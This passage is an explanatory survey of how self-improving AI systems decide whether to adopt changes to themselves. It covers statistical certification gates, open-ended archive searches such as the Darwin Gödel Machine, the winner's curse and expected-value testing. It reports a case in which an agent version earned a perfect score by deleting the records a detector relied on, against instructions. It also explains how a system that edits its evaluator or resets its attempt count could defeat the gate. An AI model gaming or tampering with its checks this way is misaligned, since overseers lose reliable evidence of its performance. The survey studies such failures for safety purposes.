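The statistical view answers the argument from accumulated risk in this way. Wu and colleagues do not present the statistics as new. They point out that in 2021 Feng, Emerson and Simon had already analysed rules for approving a long series of updates to medical prediction models.

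### How many comparisons it takes

A gate with stricter levels needs more evidence to recognise an improvement. Wu and colleagues calculate how much for a simpler test whose sample size the designer fixes in advance. Suppose the candidate's true gain is μ and the designer accepts a probability β of missing it. The test succeeds with probability at least 1 − β if the number of pairs *n* satisfies

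*n* > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²

With an error budget of 0.05, α₁ is 0.025 at the first attempt. A 90 per cent chance of detecting a true gain means that β = 0.1. Then √ln(1/α₁) is about 1.921, √ln(1/β) is about 1.517, and the square of their sum is 11.82. For a true gain of 0.05 (five more sound repairs in every hundred bugs), multiplying by 2/0.05² = 800 gives about 9,500 pairs.

| Attempt | Error level | Wealth needed in the betting test | Pairs needed in the fixed-size test |
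|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 40 | about 9,500 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 120 | about 11,000 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 2,200 | about 14,700 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 202,000 | about 20,100 |

The number of pairs needed grows slowly with the number of attempts (the hundredth test needs only about twice as many as the first) but much faster as the gain gets smaller. Reducing the gain from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies every figure in the last column by 25, so the first attempt would need about 236,000 pairs.

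These numbers of pairs are certain to be enough for one particular test, and a better test may need fewer. Even so, they would be a serious obstacle for the coding agent. If its users send it ten bugs a day, it will need more than two and a half years to collect 9,500 fresh ones.

### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues first tried their gate on a problem small enough for them to know every true score. The system had to estimate the areas under 36 curves using Simpson's rule, which divides a curve into intervals and approximates each piece. It started with 16 intervals and could move among seven settings from 8 to 64. A version's score was the share of the 36 curves on which its error stayed within a tolerance. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 series of 40 proposals for each gate, with these results at a tolerance of 0.001:

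| Gate | Series with a false adoption | Final score | Pairs per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening on eight pairs only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test at 5% each time | none | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then tests within an error budget | none | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | none | 47.2% | 0 |

Screening alone led to a false adoption in about three-quarters of the series, and every one of those series included a change that made the system strictly worse. Certificates under the error budget prevented these errors but required about 8.9 times as many evaluations. No errors occurred in 2,000 series, so the true error rate with certificates is probably below about 0.2 per cent.

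Confirming each candidate at the 5 per cent level, with no budget across the series, did just as well and used slightly fewer pairs. The improvement in this experiment therefore came from the second test, and the budget had no measurable effect. At a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, even the second test was unnecessary, because screening alone made no errors and reached the same final score as the other gates with less than a third of the evaluations the budgeted gate used.

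The error budget reduced false adoptions in a second experiment, which simulated candidate changes with positive, zero or negative true effects. Confirmation at 5 per cent per test led to a false adoption in 3.4 to 4.0 per cent of series, depending on the setting, compared with 0.15 to 0.2 per cent under the budget. But almost all of the prevented errors were adoptions of changes with no effect, because confirmation without the budget adopted a harmful change in at most one series out of 2,000.

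The budget also caused the system to miss improvements. When the strongest available gain was 0.10, it accepted 0.32 beneficial changes per series on average, compared with 1.30 under plain confirmation. Part of the loss came from the stake, λ = 0.2, which was too high for gains of that size. Wu and colleagues calculate that the betting test had a 4.6 per cent chance of accepting such a candidate at the tenth attempt. No test with the same error level and limit of 512 observations could have done better than 14.6 per cent, which limits how much a better stake could have helped.

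Their only certified run with a learning system was much shorter. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. They then continued training three copies at different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. They took the copy that did best on the development images and ran a confirmation test on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of about 50,000 images. In this run, the gate used a fixed-size test instead of the betting certificate.

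Only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws, and only the incumbent was right on 954, so the gate adopted the candidate. On a further set of images, accuracy rose from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent. Wu and colleagues then trained three more copies from the new version. The best had gained 0.4 points on the development images, but in the confirmation test it won 401 draws and lost 405, so the gate kept the incumbent.

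The run shows that such a gate can accept a large improvement and then reject a doubtful one in a real training loop. It consisted of two attempts, too few to show how often the gate errs over a long series. A plain 5 per cent significance test would also have rejected the second candidate.

### Certifying a version or a procedure

The adopted classifier was trained at a learning rate of 0.01. The certificate covers only that frozen version, so it does not show that the system should use the same rate whenever it trains a classifier. The 25,000 draws were used to measure how that version does on different images, not how the result of training would vary if the system trained again from another random starting point.

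To certify the training procedure, the system would have to run the old and new procedures many times and treat each pair of runs as a single observation. The certificate would then apply to the average result of a run, not to any particular classifier a run produced. Wu and colleagues therefore require the designer to declare, before the test begins, whether the system will adopt a training procedure or a particular classifier.

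Certifying a procedure usually takes far longer than comparing two versions. In the ImageNet-100 experiment, a comparison on 25,000 draws took about half a minute, whereas training one copy took about 23 minutes. At that rate, 9,500 pairs of training runs would take roughly ten months. A test that accounted for how little training results vary could require far fewer pairs, but a handful of runs is rarely enough. In an earlier experiment, 25 paired training runs on another set of images showed an average gain of 2.35 points, but the reported lower limit on the gain was almost 80 points below zero. Wu and colleagues no longer count that case as a certified improvement in the revised paper.

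The coding agent's instruction file is a version, and the prompt it uses to write new rules after a failure is a procedure. Suppose someone rewrites that prompt, and the first instruction file it produces passes a test on thousands of bugs. The agent then has good evidence for adopting the file, but only one observation about the prompt, which it will use to write new rules after every later failure.

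### Why adoptions may run out

Because the threshold rises with every attempt, a system might eventually stop adopting changes. Wu and colleagues prove that it will if each attempt can gather only a limited amount of evidence. Suppose each attempt uses at most *N* fresh comparisons, each a win or a loss. Any given sequence of *N* results is at most 2^*N* times as probable for a better candidate as for one exactly as good as the incumbent. So if the test on attempt *k* accepts an equally good candidate with probability at most α_k, it accepts a better one with probability at most 2^*N* × α_k. Adding this up over all attempts shows that the expected number of adoptions is at most 2^*N* × δ, which is finite, so the probability of infinitely many adoptions is zero.

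The theorem gives no practical forecast of when adoptions will stop. With 512 comparisons per attempt and a budget of 0.05, the limit on the expected number of adoptions has 153 digits. A system can also avoid the theorem's condition by gathering more comparisons at later attempts, and the earlier table suggests that this need not take many extra comparisons as long as the gains stay the same size.

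But a score between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.05 at most 20 times, so in an endless series of real improvements the gains would have to shrink towards zero. Halving the gain quadruples the number of pairs required in the fixed-size test. In practice, the amount of testing required is likely to stop a system long before it reaches the limit set by the theorem.

Cai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering how high the score can rise. They study a gate that requires a sufficient gain on tasks the incumbent fails and limits the average change on tasks it already does well. The gate counts the full allowed change as a possible loss. Suppose the incumbent fails 10 per cent of the time, the allowed change is 0.05 and measurement errors total 0.02. Once the incumbent's score reaches 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.935, the gate cannot validate any further improvement, even a real one. Measuring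 each candidate's actual losses, instead of assuming the largest allowed loss, raises this ceiling.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe by measuring a fixed set of features. If safe and unsafe changes overlap on those features, and the error permitted on attempt *k* falls at least as fast as 1/*k*ᵖ for some *p* > 1, as the schedule δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)] does, then the expected number of safe changes the gate accepts is finite.

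Some schedules that fall more slowly avoid this result while keeping the total risk finite, but they do not help much over any realistic period. Scrivens calculates that a gate allowed to accept an average of one unsafe change over a million steps could accept at most about 87 safe ones. This assumes that safe and unsafe changes lie one standard deviation apart on what the gate measures. A gate that gathers more evidence at each attempt can distinguish them better, and the limit no longer applies in the same form.

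### Looser and cheaper gates

The 2026 gates differ mainly in how much risk they accept over a whole run and in how they save on evaluations. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) sets no limit on the risk over a whole run. It uses the same kind of bet as Wu and colleagues, but allows a 5 per cent chance of false adoption for each candidate, however many came before. ZayxShawn argues that a correction across rounds requires the number of tests in advance and uses up its allowance so quickly that the system misses real gains. The schedule δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)] works for any number of tests, so the first objection does not apply to it, but Wu and colleagues' results on simulated candidates support the claim about missed gains.

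ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models that edited their own prompts for answering school mathematics problems. PACE and a rival gate both used the same 40 problems in every round to judge edits, and the rival kept any edit that raised the score. When no large improvement was available, the rival adopted 13 to 21 edits per run. Between 72 and 100 per cent of these did not help on separate problems, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE adopted fewer than one edit per run. When ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, PACE adopted only the edit that removed it in each of five runs.

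PACE's guarantee covers the test of a candidate but not how the system came to propose that candidate. If the system wrote the candidate after seeing results on the same 40 problems, the candidate may suit those problems better than it suits others, and the bets may no longer be fair. ZayxShawn treats this as an empirical question. Five runs per model are enough to show a large difference from the rival gate, but too few to measure a small error rate.

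*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) also sets a budget for the whole run, but its gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of adopted changes that are bad. A 5 per cent limit would permit about five bad changes in a hundred adoptions, whereas a 5 per cent error budget limits the probability of adopting even one. TRUST also loosens its threshold as adoptions accumulate, and a language model uses the history so far to direct more of the budget to candidates it rates as promising.

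TRUST reuses its test tasks, so it requires a higher score on tasks it may have used before. Its guarantee depends on the designer making this correction at least as large as the advantage a bad candidate gets from reuse. In experiments with question answering and programming, a gate that accepted any higher score made bad adoptions 45.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for TRUST. Gao and colleagues also report higher final scores with TRUST than with PACE or the budgeted gate of Wu and colleagues.

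TRUST's guarantee does not cover losses smaller than a tolerance that the designer sets. A tolerance makes good changes easier to accept, but the small losses it permits can add up to a gradual decline. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on the work of Wu and colleagues with a gate that also has a tolerance. This gate also allows for the possibility that an edit will change the situations the agent meets. It estimates how much the distribution of the candidate's scores differs from the incumbent's, and lowers its estimate of the gain accordingly.

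Sengupta leaves open whether the combined method keeps the original guarantee when the agent generates both the proposals and the data, and notes that the method may keep rejecting changes indefinitely. He did not use this gate in the live software-engineering runs because it took too long. The improvements he reports there, four and five extra tasks solved out of 52, are therefore not evidence of how well the gate works.

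*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate, BranchCert, that reduces the amount of testing by comparing a whole batch of candidates with one incumbent. It runs the incumbent at most once on each task and uses the result in every comparison. It goes through the tasks in random order and stops when there is enough evidence to accept a candidate or to conclude that none is better by the required margin, or when it reaches its testing limit. It also uses scores from earlier rounds to predict the results of new comparisons. Wrong predictions make the test longer but not less reliable, because the gate sets them before it draws the random order.

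Wang and colleagues tested BranchCert on six series in which a language model rewrote its own system prompt over eight rounds. On average, BranchCert used 19.4 per cent of the scores needed for a full evaluation of a round, and it always reached the same decision as the full evaluation. A gate that accepted the first candidate to beat the incumbent on three tasks adopted a candidate that fell short of the requirement in 57.8 per cent of runs. With the same number of evaluations, a system using BranchCert could also complete three times as many rounds as one that ran full evaluations.

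BranchCert's guarantee applies to the fixed set of tasks in the table. When Wang and colleagues tested the final prompts on 500 new mathematics problems, accuracy had risen by an average of 4.9 points across the six series. One series gained 13.8 points, nearly half of the total gain.

### What the guarantee assumes

The limit on false adoption can hold even if the objective changes between attempts, provided that each test measures the current objective. But the adoptions are sure to add up to an improvement only if the objective stays the same. Suppose the coding agent's users score it first on the speed of its repairs, then on their reliability, and then on speed again. Each adopted version may beat the one before it on the measure used at the time, yet the last version may be both slower and less reliable than the first. The score must also reflect what the users care about. A change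 with no effect and a change that deletes customers' data each count as one false adoption, and the certificate doesn't limit how much harm a false adoption can do.

The test tasks must also be a fair sample of the work the score is meant to measure. In the ImageNet-100 run, the system froze the candidate and then drew images at random from a fixed pool. This gives a valid test of average accuracy on that pool, even if some images come up again. But a system that receives enough feedback from the pool may learn its peculiarities and improve there without improving on other images. The certificate also does not cover distribution shift after adoption, even if the system starts a new budget each month.

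Finally, the system must not be able to edit the evaluator. Wu and colleagues place the scoring rule, the test data, the certificate's code and the record of the budget in a layer that no candidate may change. A small edit to that layer could defeat the scheme. For example, if the system could reset its count of attempts after each failure, every test would run at the first test's level of 0.025. After 40 independent tests of useless candidates, each with exactly that error rate, the probability of at least one false adoption would be about 64 per cent, even though the recorded budget would still be 5 per cent.

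A certificate issued under the old evaluator therefore cannot justify replacing that evaluator, so the replacement needs a separate argument. The proof that no edit to the instruction file can alter the gate would be useful because the coding agent's statistical tests depend on this being true.

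## The case for trying many changes and keeping the best

People who hold the search view think a statistical gate discards too much, because it rejects any candidate that fails to beat the incumbent. They argue that nobody can predict what a change to a complex system will do, so the system has to run the change to find out. They also argue that a version with a disappointing score may lead to a much better one later, so the system should keep many versions and build on several of them.

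In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the example of a test-running tool to show how hard it is to predict whether a change will help. Such a tool would seem likely to help a coding agent, but if it is designed for one setup, it may confuse the agent in another. They compare their approach to biological evolution, in which nothing verifies a mutation before it affects an organism.

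For example, the coding agent might try one version of its new rule that runs only the tests for the edited file, and another that also runs the tests for every file that depends on the edited file.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine searches

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests on coding benchmarks. It starts with a single coding agent made up of a language model with fixed weights, a tool for running commands and a simple tool for editing files. The agent can edit the program around the model like any other code. Each run produces 80 new versions of the agent.

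To make a new version, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier ones. Suppose version *i* solves a share α_i of its test tasks and already has *n*_i children that can still edit code. Its weight is

*w*_i = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α_i − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*_i)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The formula favours versions that score well and that the search has not yet used much. A version that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 40 per cent and has none gets 0.27. Even a childless version at 20 per cent gets 0.05, so the search can always return to it.

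A separate model then reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent makes that change to its own code, which creates the child. The system tests the child on 10 tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the system tests the strongest versions on another 140 tasks. Every child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

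This design has almost no gate, which is reasonable because nobody uses the versions during the search. A bad child wastes the money spent on testing it and its descendants, but harms no users. The coding agent could search this way on a spare machine. If it edited its instruction file during live work, every poor version would be used to repair users' software.

### What the search found

The best version solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, up from 20.0 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The original editing tool could only overwrite whole files, but later versions could replace a chosen piece of text. Some versions also made several attempts at a task and asked a model to pick the best.

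Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from the 50 tasks used during the search:

| Search method | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always build on the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keep only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

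The last row exaggerates the value of an archive, because that system also lacked a gate. It replaced its incumbent with any child that could still edit code, whatever the child's score. Always building on the highest scorer is a fairer comparison, and the full system beat that by 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. Cost also complicates the comparison, because a complete run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run of either method in the last two rows cost about $10,000.

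The ancestry of the best SWE-bench version more directly supports keeping weak versions. Twice in that line, a version scored below its parent but later had better descendants. A rule requiring every change to improve the score would have ended the line at the first drop, although the search might have found an equally good version elsewhere.

Later systems have passed these scores, mostly because they use better models. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.2 per cent on SWE-bench before any self-modification, and that changes to its harness added at most 2.6 points.

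### A perfect score for a false fix

A search that generates many versions and favours the highest scorers will also favour any version that gets its score by cheating. Zhang and colleagues found such a version when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in a language model. The fault was that, given very long inputs, the model sometimes made up test output showing that every test had passed.

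They scored each new version by how well it prevented this, using a detector whose code the agents could not see while modifying themselves. One version partly solved the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications without solving the problem. It removed the records that the detector relied on, despite being told to leave them alone.

Ranking by measured score therefore put the false fix above the real one. Repeating the test would not have helped, because the false fix would have scored 2.0 every time. Hiding the detector made this kind of cheating less frequent but did not prevent it. If a search ranks by score, one cheating version among its 150 attempts is enough to make it pick the wrong winner.

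### A version's score and its descendants' scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that a version with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself, since both are coding work. Wang and colleagues, who designed the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that a version's own score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. They borrowed the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, which is an ancestor together with all its descendants, to define a measure called clade-metaproductivity (CMP):

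CMP(*a*) = E[max *U*(*a*′) over all *a*′ in *C*(*a*)]

Here *C*(*a*) is the clade of version *a* when the search ends, *U* is a version's true score, and E is the average over the ways the search might go. So CMP is the expected true score of the clade's best member. This form assumes the system can recognise the best member at the end. The general definition uses the score of whichever member the system would pick.

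Wang and colleagues prove that a system with exact knowledge of CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final version's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every modification uses the same amount. No real system knows CMP exactly, so the theorem is a reason to estimate it but does not guarantee that the estimate will lead to good choices.

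The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates CMP by adding up the test results of the whole clade and taking the share of tests passed. Suppose two versions of the coding agent each have two children:

| Version | Its own tests | Its children's tests | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 and 7 of 20 | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| B | 9 of 20 | 12 of 20 and 13 of 20 | 34 of 60 (57%) |

A search guided by each version's own score would build on A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually build on B. It draws a random success rate for each clade from the range that fits the results so far, then builds on the version whose clade has the highest draw. Clades with few results have a wide range, so they are still sometimes chosen.

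The estimate is an average, whereas CMP is a maximum, so one excellent descendant among many poor ones may go unnoticed. The system reduces this problem by giving more tests to versions that do well, so they count for more in the average. But a version with no children has only its own results, so the system learns nothing extra about that version until some descendants have been created and tested.

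To check the estimate, Wang and colleagues compared each method's guide with the best score that a version's descendants later reached. They left out the version's own tests and the branch containing its best descendant, so that the clade estimate could not include the score it was meant to predict. They also checked the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always builds on the best version so far. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relationship. The weighted figures count a version more heavily when its prediction is based on more tests.

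| Guide to future success | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, in SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Clade estimate, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

A version's own score only weakly predicts how well its descendants will do. The clade estimate did better in every column, although its lead over SICA on SWE-bench shrinks from 0.33 to 0.07 without the weighting. Each method's figures come from its own search, so the methods were tested on different sets of versions.

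The benchmark results are less decisive. Each system started from an agent that solved 40 per cent of 60 SWE-bench tasks and had a limit of 800 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 per cent (34 tasks), the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 per cent (32) and SICA 50.0 per cent (30). Chance could easily account for a gap of two tasks, and repeated errors after 360 tests may have held SICA's score down. On Polyglot, the scores rose from 20.3 per cent to 30.5, 27.1 and 25.4 per cent respectively. The savings in processor time were clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 hours on SWE-bench against 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, though part of the saving came from running more work in parallel.

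In a longer search with 8,000 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of the benchmark. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the score rose from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent.

### Helping now and helping later

A system can test whether a change helps with its present work or helps it make better changes later. The coding agent's new testing rule is supposed to speed up repairs now. A tool that sorts the agent's failure records by cause would repair no bugs, but it might improve the next ten rules the agent writes. A gate that tests candidates only on bug repairs would reject the tool because it would show no effect.

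The two kinds of benefit are easiest to separate outside coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that getting better at writing poetry does not make an agent better at editing its own code. They extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that one editable program contains both the part that performs tasks and the part that writes modifications.

To find out whether the modifying part had improved, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested it on a new kind of task. After a search on reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, it could produce better graders of olympiad mathematics solutions. A further test showed that nearly all of this benefit came from the modifying part, which had given itself a lasting memory and a way to track the performance of earlier versions. The experiment measures improvement in the ability to improve, but the researchers say it does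 not establish that such progress accelerates. The language models, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parents all stayed fixed.

Lin, Wu and colleagues also found that a model that is better at a task isn't always better at writing improvements. They had seven language models write harness updates for the same agents. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points, and the smallest model's updates helped about as much as those of Claude Opus 4.6. The Darwin Gödel Machine did 11 points better on SWE-bench when improved versions wrote the changes, but it kept the same model and changed the program around it, while Lin, Wu and colleagues changed the model and kept the update procedure fixed. Both results could hold, because a better program may help a model write changes even if a stronger model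 would not.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick a lucky one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how far the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain on average, when the system tests all the candidates on fresh tasks:

overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × σ × κ_K

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured effects, and *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates. κ_K is how many standard deviations above average the best of *K* candidates tends to be, about 1.54 for ten candidates.

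Suppose the coding agent repairs 70 per cent of bugs and tries ten new rules on 50 bugs each, and none of the rules has any effect. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so the highest-scoring rule will appear to add about 10 points. If the rules' real effects instead vary as much as the noise does, the highest-scoring rule will appear about 14 points better than the average rule but really be about 7 points better, so choosing it still helps.

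A rule that accepts any measured gain has a similar problem even with one candidate. If a change lowers the true score by 2 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the change will pass about 16 per cent of the time. When it passes, its measured gain will average about 1 point.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best version scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to choose it, but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14 per cent on both, so the gain was 24.0 points on the 50 tasks and 16.5 points on the full benchmark. Some of the difference may be due to changes that suited those 50 tasks in particular.

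Defenders of search can reply that this inflates the reported gain more than it damages the search. The system can measure the winner again on fresh tasks, and an archive lets it return to a version that first scored low by chance. Pooling results across a clade also reduces noise. A system may even add its own safeguard. *BOXBOX* (2026) describes a system that speeds up software and edits its own harness, where one edit added a rule to alternate measurements of the old and new software whenever an apparent gain is close to the noise.

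### Comparisons at equal cost

A search runs the model many times, and extra attempts alone can raise a model's score. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared harness changes with repeated attempts, allowing each method five attempts per task. The comparison used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and averaged the results over three models. In the right-hand column, the methods could also see whether an attempt had passed the task's tests.

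| Method | Score without test results | Score with test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Rewrite one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Rewrite the harness separately for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

In the right-hand column, repeated attempts have the advantage of tests that pick out a correct answer, and users' bugs rarely come with such tests. But five independent attempts also beat the shared harness by 4.9 points without the tests. An improved harness needs only one attempt at each task, so it could still use less compute if its gains carried over to new tasks. They did not in this experiment, where the rewritten harness scored 63.2 per cent on 34 tasks kept out of the search, the same as the original.

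These results weaken the claim that a better score shows a better harness, but they do not test the full search view. The method ran for five rounds and built on a single line of versions, while the Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 versions and could return to any that worked. The benchmark may also leave little room for improvement, since strong models already solve most of its tasks with a simple harness. Lin, Wu and colleagues found the same pattern on SWE-bench, where harness updates raised one mid-range model's score by 19.3 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by only 2.6. Both figures are the best of three results, so they are probably a little too high.

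Wang, Zhu and colleagues found large gains where the tasks were unfamiliar and gave detailed feedback. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover, rewriting the harness during play raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 43.3 to 77.5 within the same limit of 2,000 actions. Each harness was specific to one game, so the result shows that self-modification can help an agent adapt to one task, but not whether the changes would help with others. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) kept a varied pool of harnesses and also saw large gains on moderately hard games, but none on NetHack, which was too hard for the underlying model.

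Other experiments have found gains on tasks that were not used to devise the changes. In *Self-Harness* (2026), scores rose for all nine pairings of model and benchmark, both on the tasks used to devise changes and on a second set. But the system rejects changes that improve one set's score and lower the other's, so the second set is not an independent check. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, never ran the held-out tasks during the search. Two strong models gained about 5 points each, and three runs with one of them gave similar results. A weaker model gained 1.9 points, which could be chance, and another ended below its starting score. Xu's system kept no archive and adopted each new version that passed basic engineering checks, whatever its score. Its gains are evidence that a system can learn from trial runs, but not that it needs to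 keep many versions.

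## The case for weighing expected gains, losses and the value of a test

Tests use time and money, and a gate that keeps testing until the evidence passes a fixed threshold does so regardless of how much is at stake. On the expected-value view, the coding agent should compare the expected value of adopting the new rule now, testing it first, and leaving the old file alone. To do this, it needs a probability and a value for each effect the rule might have. A Gödel machine also compares expected rewards, but it must prove that one is larger than the other, while the expected-value view requires only a best estimate.

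### When a test is worth running

Suppose the new rule is to run only the tests for the edited file. The agent estimates a probability of 0.7 that the rule is good and will save the company's engineers 2 days of work over the next month. Otherwise the rule is bad, and the engineers will lose 5 days finding and repairing breakages. On average, adopting the rule at once is worth

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.1 days

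Leaving the old file alone is worth 0, so that is the better choice even though the rule would probably help.

The agent could also run a test, which uses 0.3 of a day, and adopt the rule only if it passes. Suppose the test is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the rule is good or bad. The probability that the rule is good and passes is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the probability that it is bad and passes is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Testing first is then worth

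0.63 × 2 − 0.03 × 5 − 0.3 = 0.81 days

If the test is right only 56 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.392 × 2 − 0.132 × 5 − 0.3 = −0.176 days, so the agent should skip the test and keep the old file. A test that takes 0.3 days has to be right about 62 per cent of the time to be worth running. Even a perfect test would gain 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 days, so the agent should never spend more than that on testing this rule.

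Now suppose that someone can restore the old file quickly enough to cut the loss from a bad rule to 1 day:

| Choice | Bad rule costs 5 days | Rollback cuts the loss to 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the old file alone | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt at once | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| Test first (right 90% of the time) | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Test first (right 56% of the time) | −0.176 | 0.352 |

With rollback, adopting a rule at once is better than testing it first. The better test still stops nine in ten bad rules, which saves 0.27 days on average, but it also rejects one in ten good rules, which loses 0.14 days. The net gain of 0.13 days is less than the 0.3 days the test takes. Testing becomes the better choice again if a bad rule loses more than about 1.6 days. The calculation assumes that someone notices the fault and that restoring the file undoes most of the harm. Restoring the file would not do that if a bad repair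 had deleted customers' data.

A statistical gate with a 5 per cent error limit would rule out a test that passes one bad rule in ten, and would never allow an untested rule to be adopted. On the expected-value view, the acceptable error rate depends on how much harm the errors would do, so a change that might delete data needs stronger evidence than one that might only be useless.

The value of a test also depends on how long the change will stay in use. If the rule's gains and losses stay the same each month for three months and the test still takes 0.3 days, even the poor test is just worth running (3 × 0.124 − 0.3 = 0.072 days). This is a reason to test a standing rule more carefully than a one-off action.

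The weak point of the calculation is the 0.7 probability, which the agent estimated itself. At 0.72, adopting the change at once would be better than leaving the file alone. But running the better test remains the best of the three choices for any probability between about 0.35 and 0.89, so a rough estimate is often enough to show that a test is worthwhile. The agent also has to estimate how reliable the test is, and it will overestimate this if the test has the same blind spots as the rule. A change to how the agent estimates probabilities is even harder to evaluate, because the agent would judge the change using the same reasoning that is being changed.

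Engineers of self-adaptive software rarely make the full calculation. Hezavehi found that most methods for choosing an adaptation consider only its estimated benefit, several also consider cost, and very few consider risk. In the example, an agent that counted only the expected benefit would value the rule at 1.4 days and adopt it. The methods that consider cost usually count what it takes to carry out the change, such as the battery energy a sensor network uses to send out new settings. One of the few methods that consider risk, designed for ambulance dispatching, monitors how often obstacles prevent the system from meeting its goals and switches countermeasures when this happens too often.

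### Acting and learning at the same time

The example treats testing and using the rule as separate steps, but many systems can learn how a change works only by using it. In 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum coined the term dual control for the problem of choosing actions that both steer a system and reveal how it works. In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) describe the two parts of such an action as caution, which keeps the system stable, and probing, which improves the controller's knowledge of it. The controller has to balance the two, because too much probing leads to poor control and too much caution leads to poor learning. Machine learning researchers call the same conflict the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

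A small example shows how they compete. A controller chooses an input *u*, and the output is

*y* = *bu* + noise

The target is *y* = 1, but the controller does not know *b*, the strength of the input's effect. Its estimate of *b* has a mean of 1 and a variance *v* of 1. Leaving out the noise, the expected squared error is

(1 − *u*)² + *vu*²

An input of 1 would be exactly right if *b* were 1, but its expected squared error is 1. An input of 0.5 halves that, so a cautious controller would choose 0.5. If the noise has a variance of 0.25 and both uncertainties follow the normal distribution, the variance of *b* after the controller sees the output is

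*v*′ = 0.25*v* / (0.25 + *vu*²)

The larger input doubles the expected error now but leaves an uncertainty of 0.2 for later steps, compared with 0.5 after the cautious input. Whether it is the better choice depends on how many steps remain.

Caution can also prevent almost all learning. If the variance starts at 99, the cautious input is 0.01, and the variance falls only to 95. The coding agent would have the same problem if it refused every rule whose effects it did not know. If it adopted the rule of testing only the edited file, it could still run the full test suite on one repair in ten as a probe. This would take time, but its logs would keep some evidence of breakages in other files, which the rule would otherwise remove.

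*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that ordinary adaptive control uses only past observations, while dual control also accounts for future ones. An exact plan would have to cover every observation the controller might make and its response to each, so researchers have spent decades on approximations.

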